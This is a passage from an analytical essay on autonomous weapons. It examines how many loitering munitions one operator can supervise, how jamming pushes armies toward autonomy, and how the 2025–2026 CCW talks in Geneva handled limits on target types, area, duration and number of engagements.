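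None of these remedies would help much if the army's procedures required reviewers to trust the machine more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior officers' decisions would then be at fault, not an individual operator's bias.

### People without machines also err

These failures do not show that people would do better alone. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

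People may even reject good advice because of how following it would make them look. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants with such concerns followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the advice was 85% accurate but replaced it with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. An army that praised reviewers for every rejection might also lead them to reject good advice. Rejecting a correct target nomination usually spares a lawful target, but rejecting a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian can kill everyone on board.

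A fair test would compare people alone, the machine alone and the two together, on the same targets and in realistic conditions. It would also count the total number of mistakes as well as the error rate. Suppose an unaided team picks 20 targets a day and gets 4 wrong, an error rate of 20%. With the machine, the same team approves 92.5 targets a day and gets 7 wrong, or 7.6%. Each strike is much less likely to hit the wrong target, but there are three more wrong strikes a day. Whether civilians are safer depends on what the army would otherwise have done about the additional targets. Using the machine has probably saved lives if the army would have shelled them without checking, but it has led to some deaths if the army would have left them alone.

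## How many weapons one person can supervise

Even an officer who judges every target well can fall behind if software nominates targets faster than anyone can check them. Capacity, the number of weapons or nominations a person can handle in a given time, is separate from the quality of that person's judgement. An operator who approves everything at a glance can get through a great many nominations, while a very careful one may leave half the targets unchecked.

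Armies want autonomy partly because of this limit. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that a large group of robots could need more remote pilots than an army has. Even one drone can take up a person's full attention. Under US civil rules, a person needs a waiver to fly more than one small drone at a time (*GURU*, 2026).

### Neglect time and interaction time

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, described it in 2003 as one measure of how much attention a robot demands. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to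 bring it back up. The estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can help three others while it works alone, for a total of four robots. Crandall and colleagues present this as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently.

Suppose the twelve munitions in the earlier example send pictures to one operator, who must approve every strike. Each munition nominates a target every 180 seconds and a check takes 20 seconds. That leaves 160 seconds of neglect time, so fan-out is 160/20 + 1 = 9. The operator's load, as a share of the available time, is

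12 × 20 / 180 = 1.33.

Four nominations arrive each minute, and checking them all would take the operator 80 seconds. The operator can check only three a minute, so the queue grows by one a minute. After two hours, 120 of the 480 nominations are unchecked, and the newest would have to wait 40 minutes. If the munitions instead stop searching until they get an answer, the queue cannot exceed twelve, but each munition spends a quarter of its flight waiting. The load also falls each time the operator approves a strike, because the strike uses up a munition, so nine are left after three strikes.

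These munitions nominate far more objects than the dozen or so matches that the software in the earlier calculation of false matches would produce in two hours. An army might well set the software to nominate anything that could be a radar, since a person will check. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a search-and-rescue simulator in which drones also refer possible finds to a person. A drone that detects someone with fairly high confidence stops and waits for the operator. At lower confidence, it sends an alert that expires. In a preliminary experiment, there were so many alerts that operators felt pressed to answer them and often missed other important messages. The threshold for nominating an object therefore also determines the operator's workload.

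### Why nine munitions are too many

With nine munitions the load is exactly 1, so the operator can keep up only if nominations arrive at perfectly regular intervals and no check takes longer than 20 seconds. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one operator can supervise at most six munitions.

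Queueing theory gives a similar answer. If nominations arrive at random, each check takes c seconds and the load is L, the average wait before a check begins is

L × c / (2 × (1 − L)).

| Arrangement | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 munitions, one operator, 20-second checks | 133% | Keeps growing |
| 9 munitions, one operator, 20-second checks | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 8 munitions, one operator, 20-second checks | 89% | 80 seconds |
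| 6 munitions, one operator, 20-second checks | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 12 munitions, two operators with 6 each, 20-second checks | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 12 munitions, one operator, 10-second checks | 67% | 10 seconds |

Halving the length of a check looks best in the table and needs no extra staff, but it is the only change that can make each check worse. A better display might save ten seconds by putting the picture and the map side by side. If the operator instead saves that time by no longer comparing the picture with recent intelligence, they can supervise more munitions but will judge each target less carefully. Adding an operator avoids this, though both operators may spend time on the same crane unless the software recognises that two munitions have found one object. Launching six munitions instead of twelve is the simplest change, but it slows the search.

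In practice, nominations are likely to be less evenly spread than the formula assumes. If all twelve munitions pass over the same convoy and nominate vehicles at once, the last nomination waits 220 seconds. A vehicle moving at 20 km/h covers 1.2 km in that time, so the operator may be looking at a picture of a place the vehicle has left. The average load is a poor measure of such delays. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), on robots that learn physical tasks, applies the same load formula to ten robots and gets between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, but warns that these averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

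Bursts of nominations are also likely to come when wrong nominations are most common and a wrong strike would kill the most civilians. The munitions will nominate many objects at once when they reach a town, a building site or a column of refugees with tractors and lorries.

### Experiments with several drones

The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell is fairly similar to the twelve-munition example. Twelve people, nine of them serving officers or officers in training, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy enemy air defences. They had to reroute the drones as the situation changed and, in most versions, arm and fire the weapons themselves. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired on their own, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

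Drones that needed attention had to wait because the operator was still solving the problem, was busy with another drone, or had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waiting times to the fan-out formula, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The version with the veto, which was supposed to remove most of the waiting, had the 36% drop. The same cuts would reduce nine munitions to between about three and six.

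Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. One version had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested how to spread the work. It was meant to increase operators' capacity but seems to have reduced it, because they became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

A veto window makes overload more dangerous, because the munition strikes if the operator is too busy to answer. Suppose each munition announces a strike 30 seconds ahead and a check still takes 20 seconds, so the operator must begin within ten. If six munitions each announce strikes at random times, on average once every 180 seconds, about 28% of the windows would close before the operator had finished checking, even if the operator skipped any strike it was already too late to check. With twelve munitions, it would be about 46%. Six munitions are a reasonable number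 for one person who must approve each strike, but clearly too many for one who can only veto strikes within so short a window.

More recent research also suggests that the simple formula is too generous. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the two most common versions and found that both overestimated how many robots people handled. They blame the concept of neglect time, which confuses how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who trusts a munition for too long misses its mistakes, while one who checks it too often has no time for the others. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* instead reports a maximum team size equal to or larger than fan-out, but it relies on mathematics and simulations. The experiments with people seem the better guide, because losing track of munitions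 is mostly a human problem.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people keep track of drones as a fleet grows. Six experienced drone pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature city, where simulated drones were inspecting buildings. Each pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused the simulation without warning and asked, for example, how many drones had stopped and why.

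| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Reported workload (maximum 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The fleet's output more than doubled, while the pilots' knowledge of it fell by over a quarter. An army that measured only output would conclude that 15 drones per person works well. One pilot said a large fleet left no capacity for strategy, only for keeping everyone safe. Another would be comfortable with five in the real world and would fly 15 only in a simulator. The averages are uncertain because there were only six pilots. The task was also inspecting buildings, which is easier to leave to a machine than choosing what to destroy.

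A sudden change in the number of drones can also make an operator less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy hardly changed when the previous clip had a few more or fewer drones, but after a jump of eight or more, people did worse than when the number had stayed the same. This is a weakness of dividing twelve munitions between two operators, because if one operator's equipment fails, the other goes from six munitions to twelve at once, and their load rises from 67% to 133%.

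### A hundred robots and one commander

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. In a November 2021 demonstration at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, two trained commanders took turns using a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of ground robots and small drones through a mock town. They completed their missions, and an algorithm that estimated their workload from sensor measurements classed only 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload.

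This is roughly ten times the number found in other research, but the commanders were doing a different job. They gave orders to groups, such as surveying a building, and software chose the robots and planned the routes. The hostile fighters and non-combatants in the exercise were coded tags on walls and boxes, which the robots read and looked up in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a radar or a crane. The exercise shows that one person can send a hundred robots around a town, but it did not test whether one person can check the targets that a hundred robots select.

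Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found in three experiments that large teams need group commands, but that these commands make it harder to observe and direct individual robots. That may be acceptable when the robots are surveying an area. In an attack, it means the operator can't follow each strike, even though the duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm depend on what each strike will hit.

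Software keeps making it easier to give orders, which leaves checking as the bottleneck. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), one typed sentence produced search routes for up to five drones. The median mission then returned 37 pictures reported to show an incident such as a wildfire or an oil spill. Checking them at 20 seconds each would take over twelve minutes. In a typical wildfire mission, only 57% of the pictures showed the fire. Six of eleven failed missions failed because a drone flew over the incident and the software did not report it. An operator who looks only at what the software reports cannot catch that kind of mistake. The tests involved no human operators, so they do not measure how well people would do the checking.

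### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the target is protected or that the expected civilian harm is excessive. It does not specify who must act, unlike the duties that address those who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies it primarily to the people carrying out the attack, but no one is in that role after a fire-and-forget munition has been launched.

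"Becomes apparent" could be read to let an army avoid the duty by not watching. But the same article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, which counts against that reading. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law words the duty more strongly, requiring each party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. That can hardly require a way to recall every shell, but it plausibly requires an army to use a communication link that its weapon already has, and to assign the operator no more munitions than one person can watch.

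Suspending an attack is easier with a loitering munition than with most weapons, because the munition can go back to circling while someone checks the target. A single control that suspends all twelve munitions would help when nominations arrive faster than the operator can review them. The operator could press it, then work through the nominations one by one. The munitions would lose some flying time, and their targets might get away.

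To stop a strike, an operator must notice the problem, decide that it is serious enough, send a signal over a working link, and do all this while the munition can still turn away. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the operator stops the strike in only 66% of cases. To match an artillery shell in the earlier village example, the operator would have to stop 98% of the strikes that should not happen, which would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The steps may also fail together, since an enemy who jams the link can hide the problem and block the signal.

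A NATO air strike in Serbia shows how little time a person may have to stop an attack. On 12 April 1999 an American aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica. The weapons officer was steering it by video when a passenger train came into view, and the bomb hit the train. NATO said that he had less than a second to react. A critic argued that NATO had shown the video at several times its real speed, but a committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that even on the critic's estimate he probably had less than seven or eight seconds. The officer then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee was divided over whether the second strike was reckless and recommended no prosecution. The officer was trained and had a working link to the first bomb but no time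 to use it, although there was time to call off the second strike.

Designers also have to decide what a munition does after someone calls off its attack. It needs enough height to pull out of a dive, so a signal to stop sent in the last seconds before impact comes too late. A munition that does pull out still carries a live warhead, and if it cannot land, it has to come down somewhere. An operator who diverts it from a clinic needs to know that it will not fall on the houses behind.

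### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies rely on small drones flown by video link, and each jams the other's links. In *Meatgrinder*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling and Reynolds (2023) estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and described dense Russian jamming along the front. Pilots often lose the video near the end of the flight, as the drone drops low and nears the jammers around its target.

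One response is software that finishes the attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot marks a target in the video, and the drone follows it by camera until impact. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bondar (2025) writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. No independent trial seems to have confirmed these figures, but even half that improvement would be a strong reason to adopt the software.

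Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person has selected the particular object. The pilot can no longer cancel the attack, however. If the drone flies the last 500 metres at 25 metres per second, this period lasts 20 seconds, less than the flight time of many artillery shells. The software may still switch to a similar vehicle nearby, and the pilot would not see the switch.

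The incentive extends beyond the last 500 metres. If jamming cuts the link five kilometres out, before the pilot has seen any target, only a drone that finds its own target can attack. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a likely core concern is how armed drones behave when they lose their connection to a swarm. *GURU* recounts trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of them with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. The ability to continue a mission without a link does not settle whether an aircraft should be allowed to strike.

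Autonomy is evidently not the only answer to jamming. Both armies also keep the link to some of their drones through a thin fibre-optic cable that radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable limits range, adds weight and can snag or break, and it would work poorly for twelve munitions circling over 100 square kilometres.

### What to do when the link fails

The most cautious rule forbids a munition to strike once it has lost its link. This works best if the munition needs a signal to attack rather than a signal to stop, because jamming the link then prevents the strike. Military planners will object that one jammer could stop all twelve munitions from striking, and that an air-defence unit is likely to have one. The humanitarian worry is that the rule protects civilians only when the link fails, and does nothing about an overloaded operator who approves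 every strike while the link works. An army under pressure could also quickly change the setting to allow strikes without a link.

A narrow exception would reduce the military disadvantage. If a person has approved a particular object and the link then fails, the munition could finish that attack within, say, 20 seconds. Under the earlier model of how quickly an assessment becomes outdated, the chance of a relevant change in that time is only about 0.6%, even in the village on a main road. The exception should not let the munition look for another target.

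A second option is to tighten the scope limits until one person can supervise everything within them, or until little can go wrong without supervision. For the twelve munitions, this could mean six per operator and a search area that excludes the town. Armies would object to the number of people required, since a force that wanted 600 munitions in the air would need 100 operators at a time, plus their reliefs. Hepworth and colleagues see such close control as micromanagement that assumes the machines can do very little. Humanitarian concerns would also remain, because a hundred small groups of munitions can do as much total harm as one large swarm, and a short queue gives the operator time to judge but does not remove automation bias.

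An army could instead accept that links will fail and put all the human judgement before launch. The munitions then need no operators, jamming does not stop them and no queue can form. Commanders have their own reasons to dislike this, since they cannot recall the munitions when friendly troops advance faster than planned, redirect them to a more urgent target, or stop them from wasting warheads on decoys. For civilians, the main problem is that nobody can cancel the attack when the facts change. That may be acceptable in the empty sea described earlier, but it is much harder to defend over the 100 square kilometres with cranes and a town. Heavy jamming there strengthens the military case for doing without a link, but it does not make the commander's forecast more reliable.

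States meeting in Geneva disagree about whether human control must last throughout a weapon's operation. A rule requiring this would favour the first option. Whichever option they choose, an operator's presence should count as a safeguard only if the workload has been tested. An army can test this cheaply in a simulator by sending target nominations in bursts, cutting the link at random and counting how many wrong strikes the operator stops in time.

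## Rules that states have proposed and adopted

No treaty requires armies to test how many munitions one operator can supervise, and apart from the older rules on mines and similar weapons, none limits how long or how widely an autonomous weapon may search. Governments have so far written only national policies and non-binding texts on these questions, and they disagree about whether to turn them into law.

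### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued the best-known national policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define an appropriate level or require a person to approve each strike.

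One clause requires developers to show through testing that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. In the earlier example, a munition that strays outside the 10 km by 10 km box would have to end the engagement or get operator input, and without a radio link it could only end the engagement.

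This clause keeps the weapon within the commander's intentions but does not limit what the commander may intend. A commander who intended to search a whole province for two weeks would satisfy it as long as the munitions stayed in the province and stopped on time. There is no separate limit on the number of engagements, although a commander could add one.

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without any other government's agreement. It is unconfirmed whether the 2023 version still applied unchanged in November 2026.

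### The rolling text of December 2025

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026 they left the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which met formally for 30 days in total. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text as the talks went on.

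According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The 18 December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling text* goes further by proposing that states limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously. States should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects".

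That last phrase is oddly worded, because the legal term is "military objectives". The ICRC reads the phrase as a restriction to military objectives by nature, which would exclude a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed. A government could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object too.

The draft also requires that an activated weapon be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission. Users must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it must have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Either is enough, so a fire-and-forget munition with a timer could comply.

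None of these measures includes a number, so an army could set a limit of 14 days and 10,000 square kilometres and claim to have limited the duration and the area. But the purpose of the limits in the draft is to let the people responsible for the weapon adequately anticipate and control its effects. That purpose excludes a release on this scale, although the list of measures alone does not.

The measures are also weaker than the draft's prohibitions. The draft presents them as examples of what states "should" do, but it prohibits any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. That prohibition is strongly worded but adds little to existing law, because existing law still determines how well the effects must be anticipated.

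### Did the scope limits survive?

The GGE adopted its non-binding final report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. Paragraph 36 is hard to trace through the last drafts because the chair kept renumbering the paragraphs. In the July draft, it contained both the requirement for human judgement and control and the measures for achieving it. The chair moved the measures to a later paragraph during the final session, but they seem to have been back in paragraph 36 by the last evening, since Turkey cited paragraph 36(d) when discussing mission parameters.

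The chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements from the draft, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to put it back, and the ICRC mentioned similar requests from Portugal, Ireland and Egypt. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered the number of strikes, but it considered a cap a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's judgement. Once the weapon reached the cap, a person would have to authorise it again.

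At that point, the draft still contained the limits on target types, duration and area. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that one of the control measures essentially followed the language of the 2023 report, with clarifications. He was probably referring to these limits, because the 2023 report had contained all three. When he presented the adopted report a week later, he said it still included measures for exercising control.

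Human Rights Watch did not include the scope limits in its list of what the final version had lost. So the limits on targets, duration and area most likely survived in some form, while the limit on the number of engagements and the restriction to military objectives by nature did not. None of these accounts quotes the adopted measures. The exact wording is in the final report, which UNODA lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

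| | US directive (2023) | Rolling text (December 2025) | GGE report (September 2026), from accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Target types | No general limit | Limited, and only "military objects" | Probably limited, but not to military objectives by nature |
| Area and duration | As the commander and operator intend | Limited, with a defined perimeter | Probably limited |
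| Number of engagements | No separate limit | Limited | Probably no separate limit |
| Legal force | Binding within the department | None, provisional draft | None |

Losing the limit on the number of engagements matters because a cap is the main protection when software keeps making the same mistake, as with the drilling rigs in the earlier example. Governments can still interpret "scale of operation" to include a cap, but they do not have to.

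### Predictability and other deletions

The final report also omits the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability that the July draft included. Such references had been added and removed before. In January 2026, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, reported in its *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that some participants missed such language in the rolling text. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions in the last session.

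Some states that did not oppose regulation also had doubts about words such as "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". In a United Nations transcript of the debate, the United Kingdom pointed out that none of these words has a distinct legal meaning. "Traceable", for instance, usually refers to reconstructing how software got from its data to its output, not to finding the responsible commander. Australia, Singapore and France wanted to require only adequate or sufficient predictability. Ukraine, then fighting a war with many drones, wanted to keep predictability and reliability because any responsible user would want them anyway.

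Ukraine's argument seems right, but it also suggests that the deletion may change less than it appears. According to the chair, states must still make sure that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is hardly possible if the weapon is unpredictable. But the deletion does remove an explicit basis for asking about error rates. A commander can fully understand a weapon that is still unreliable, for example because its software mistakes a crane for a radar once in 100 looks.

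According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it now covers only the law of armed conflict instead of international law as a whole. The chair described the new legal wording as a reference to international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had said during the debate that it would understand such wording to include human rights law where that applies in war. Governments may therefore continue to disagree about which law the text covers.

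The chair also removed a paragraph on making, buying, stockpiling and transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected future work to settle the matter.

### A group that people chose or a class that the machine searches

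Paragraph 25 describes which weapons the report covers. The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. By September, the draft also excluded cases in which people had determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". Several delegations asked what that phrase meant.

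On the last evening, before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair explained for the record what "a specific group" means. According to the United Nations transcript, it is a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the weapon instead decides which objects in a category of targets to identify, select and engage, it still falls under the description of an autonomous weapon.

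In the twelve-munition example, "mobile air-defence radars in these 100 square kilometres" is a category. The commander does not know which radars are there, so the munitions are autonomous weapons and the measures apply. Suppose instead that a scout has photographed six radar vehicles parked in a quarry, and the commander sends the munitions to destroy those six. This attack would fall outside the description because the commander has determined the group, even if the munitions divide the vehicles among themselves.

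Without this distinction, an army could exempt a weapon from the rules by calling every radar in a province one "group of targets". The American directive makes a similar distinction with its category of semi-autonomous weapons.

The distinction is harder to apply when targets move. If the six vehicles leave the quarry before the munitions arrive, the munitions have to find them again, perhaps on a road with cranes and lorries. Software that looks for anything resembling a radar vehicle is then searching for a category of target, even though the order was for six particular vehicles. The sensible test is whether the weapon can recognise those six or only vehicles of their kind. The chair's explanation does not include this test, but his emphasis on who determines the targets lends it some support.

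According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to adding "the moment of engagement" to the exclusion because it thought the important question was who had chosen the target, not exactly when that decision took effect. If a pilot tells a drone to strike a particular vehicle once it leaves a tunnel, the pilot has chosen the target but not the moment, so the added words could make the drone count as an autonomous weapon. The delegation's approach fits the usual worry about autonomous weapons better, but it would not cover a weapon that waits for hours beside a chosen vehicle while civilians gather around it.

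The chair added that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose or main function. This closes another loophole, because a manufacturer could otherwise sell a munition as a reconnaissance drone that happens to be able to attack. The group had considered narrower proposals based on purpose or function but did not adopt them. When the chair invited responses, only Turkey spoke, and it addressed other matters. Because no delegation disputed his explanation, it carries some weight in later interpretations of paragraph 25, although it does not bind anyone.

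### Control "throughout the operation"

The hardest negotiations were over when people have to exercise control. The chair's proposal allowed direct or indirect control of a weapon, provided people determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that the use would be lawful. Norway worried that this made a decision before activation sufficient in every case, although the duty of constant care can require a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan argued that taking care is different from being able to act, and that a commander could meet this requirement by making a careful forecast, whatever the weapon did afterwards.

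Israel thought the same sentence was too strict, because it could mean that a person must make a determination for each specific use. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the planning of a mission. It welcomed the chair's change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", since the original order might suggest continuous control over the weapon. Pakistan disliked the new order because "control" without "human" before it might include software controlling itself.

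Ireland proposed that people must keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation" of the system. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully.

Norway replied that the phrase did not require constant direct control. When the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. This largely answers Singapore, whose example concerns a single engagement. A ship's gun may be switched on for hours, and its crew can turn it off between attacks even if they cannot stop a particular burst. Only a rule that required human input into every engagement would contradict autonomy.

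Norway's reading would still rule out some weapons in some places. If an aid post appears beside a radar after launch, the commander may have a duty to reassess the attack, but cannot send a new decision to a munition without a radio link. Governments that want to use these munitions under heavy jamming therefore have a practical reason to resist the phrase, even if it is compatible with autonomy.

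The ICRC took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The United Kingdom likewise linked judgement to "measures of control" that may take effect at different points, but it was more willing than the ICRC to count measures other than direct human action.

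Turkey also recorded its interpretation on the last evening. It understood the references to control and human judgement as neither creating new legal standards nor requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It read paragraph 36(d) as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, including to protect itself and to navigate, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. This reading does not allow the weapon to change the parameters. But a commander could authorise parameters so loose that the weapon would hardly ever need to change them, such as permission to move the search area wherever radars seem likely.

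Turkey's interpretation does not bind other governments, but few would dispute its main point, that constant direct control is unnecessary. Norway and Pakistan said the same, although they wanted stronger wording. Neither the chair's later summary nor Human Rights Watch's mentions a duty to keep control throughout the operation.

Governments also disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative duties. Israel called them practical tools that may help in particular circumstances, and said that the United States and South Korea shared its understanding. The ICRC, Egypt and Bangladesh wanted them to be mandatory. The ICRC argued that the measures were already as general as they could be without becoming meaningless, since each army would still choose its own area and duration.

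### Does existing law suffice?

Russia said at a preparatory meeting in September that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It described human control as important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm from attacks.

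Hardly anyone disputes that existing law applies, but it may not give a commander enough guidance. It has no agreed limit on the size of a single attack or the age of the information it relies on. Russia's point about reducing harm repeats the argument from precision, and it is a stronger objection to a general ban than to limits on area or duration.

The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. This fits its directive, which leaves the appropriate level of judgement open. National rules have advantages, since an army can adapt them to its weapons and its officers are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. But a population under attack depends on the attacking army's rules, and has no say if that army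 loosens them.

Austria argued for a treaty because it feared that many different national approaches would undermine the application of international law. It wanted negotiations to begin on the basis of the report, although the result was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It also said that another mandate merely to discuss the issue would not settle what the experts had left open.

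China welcomed the report and said it supported the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the CCW. It asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone but did not say whether the result should be binding.

The ICRC urged states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027 that would include its proposed restriction on targets and ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It added that police use of such weapons would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Turkey, by contrast, said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

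In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement issued shortly before the review conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. They argued that some states had used the consensus rule to block progress, and that armies would make autonomous weapons part of their normal practice while diplomats talked. A deadline puts pressure on reluctant governments, but the consensus rule still allows any of them to block an agreement.

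### The review conference of November 2026

CCW parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh took place in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations by September. Stop Killer Robots found that 70 of them were CCW parties, or 55% of the treaty's 128 parties. Reports from the conference mention more than 100 states in favour of a new treaty, so either support had grown or the counts measured different things. Negotiations could start only if every party accepted the decision.

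Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The talks went on all night and ended just before 5 am on Saturday 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections. The United States also opposed binding rules.

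The conference instead gave the experts a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not contain any legal obligations. Its president, Julien Thoni, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. He said the work would take two years and clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of armed conflict and which they can regulate. This matches the approach that Switzerland and others had defended in September, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

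The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant step but conceded that it fell short of what the Secretary-General had wanted, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate gave no clear path to a binding agreement after 13 years of discussion. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) is closer to that view.

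The mandate is somewhat stronger than the previous one, since the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument rather than only formulate "elements of an instrument". But Russia did not have to give up its position that existing law is enough, and any party can still block the result in 2028. Until then, no new international rule will require commanders to limit the area, duration or number of strikes of an autonomous weapon more than the general law on attacks already does.

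Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW. States did so for cluster munitions and agreed on a ban in 2008 without every military power's consent, but Russia, China and the United States never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could cap strikes and restrict targets to military objectives by nature, but it might not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons. Russia said in September that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.
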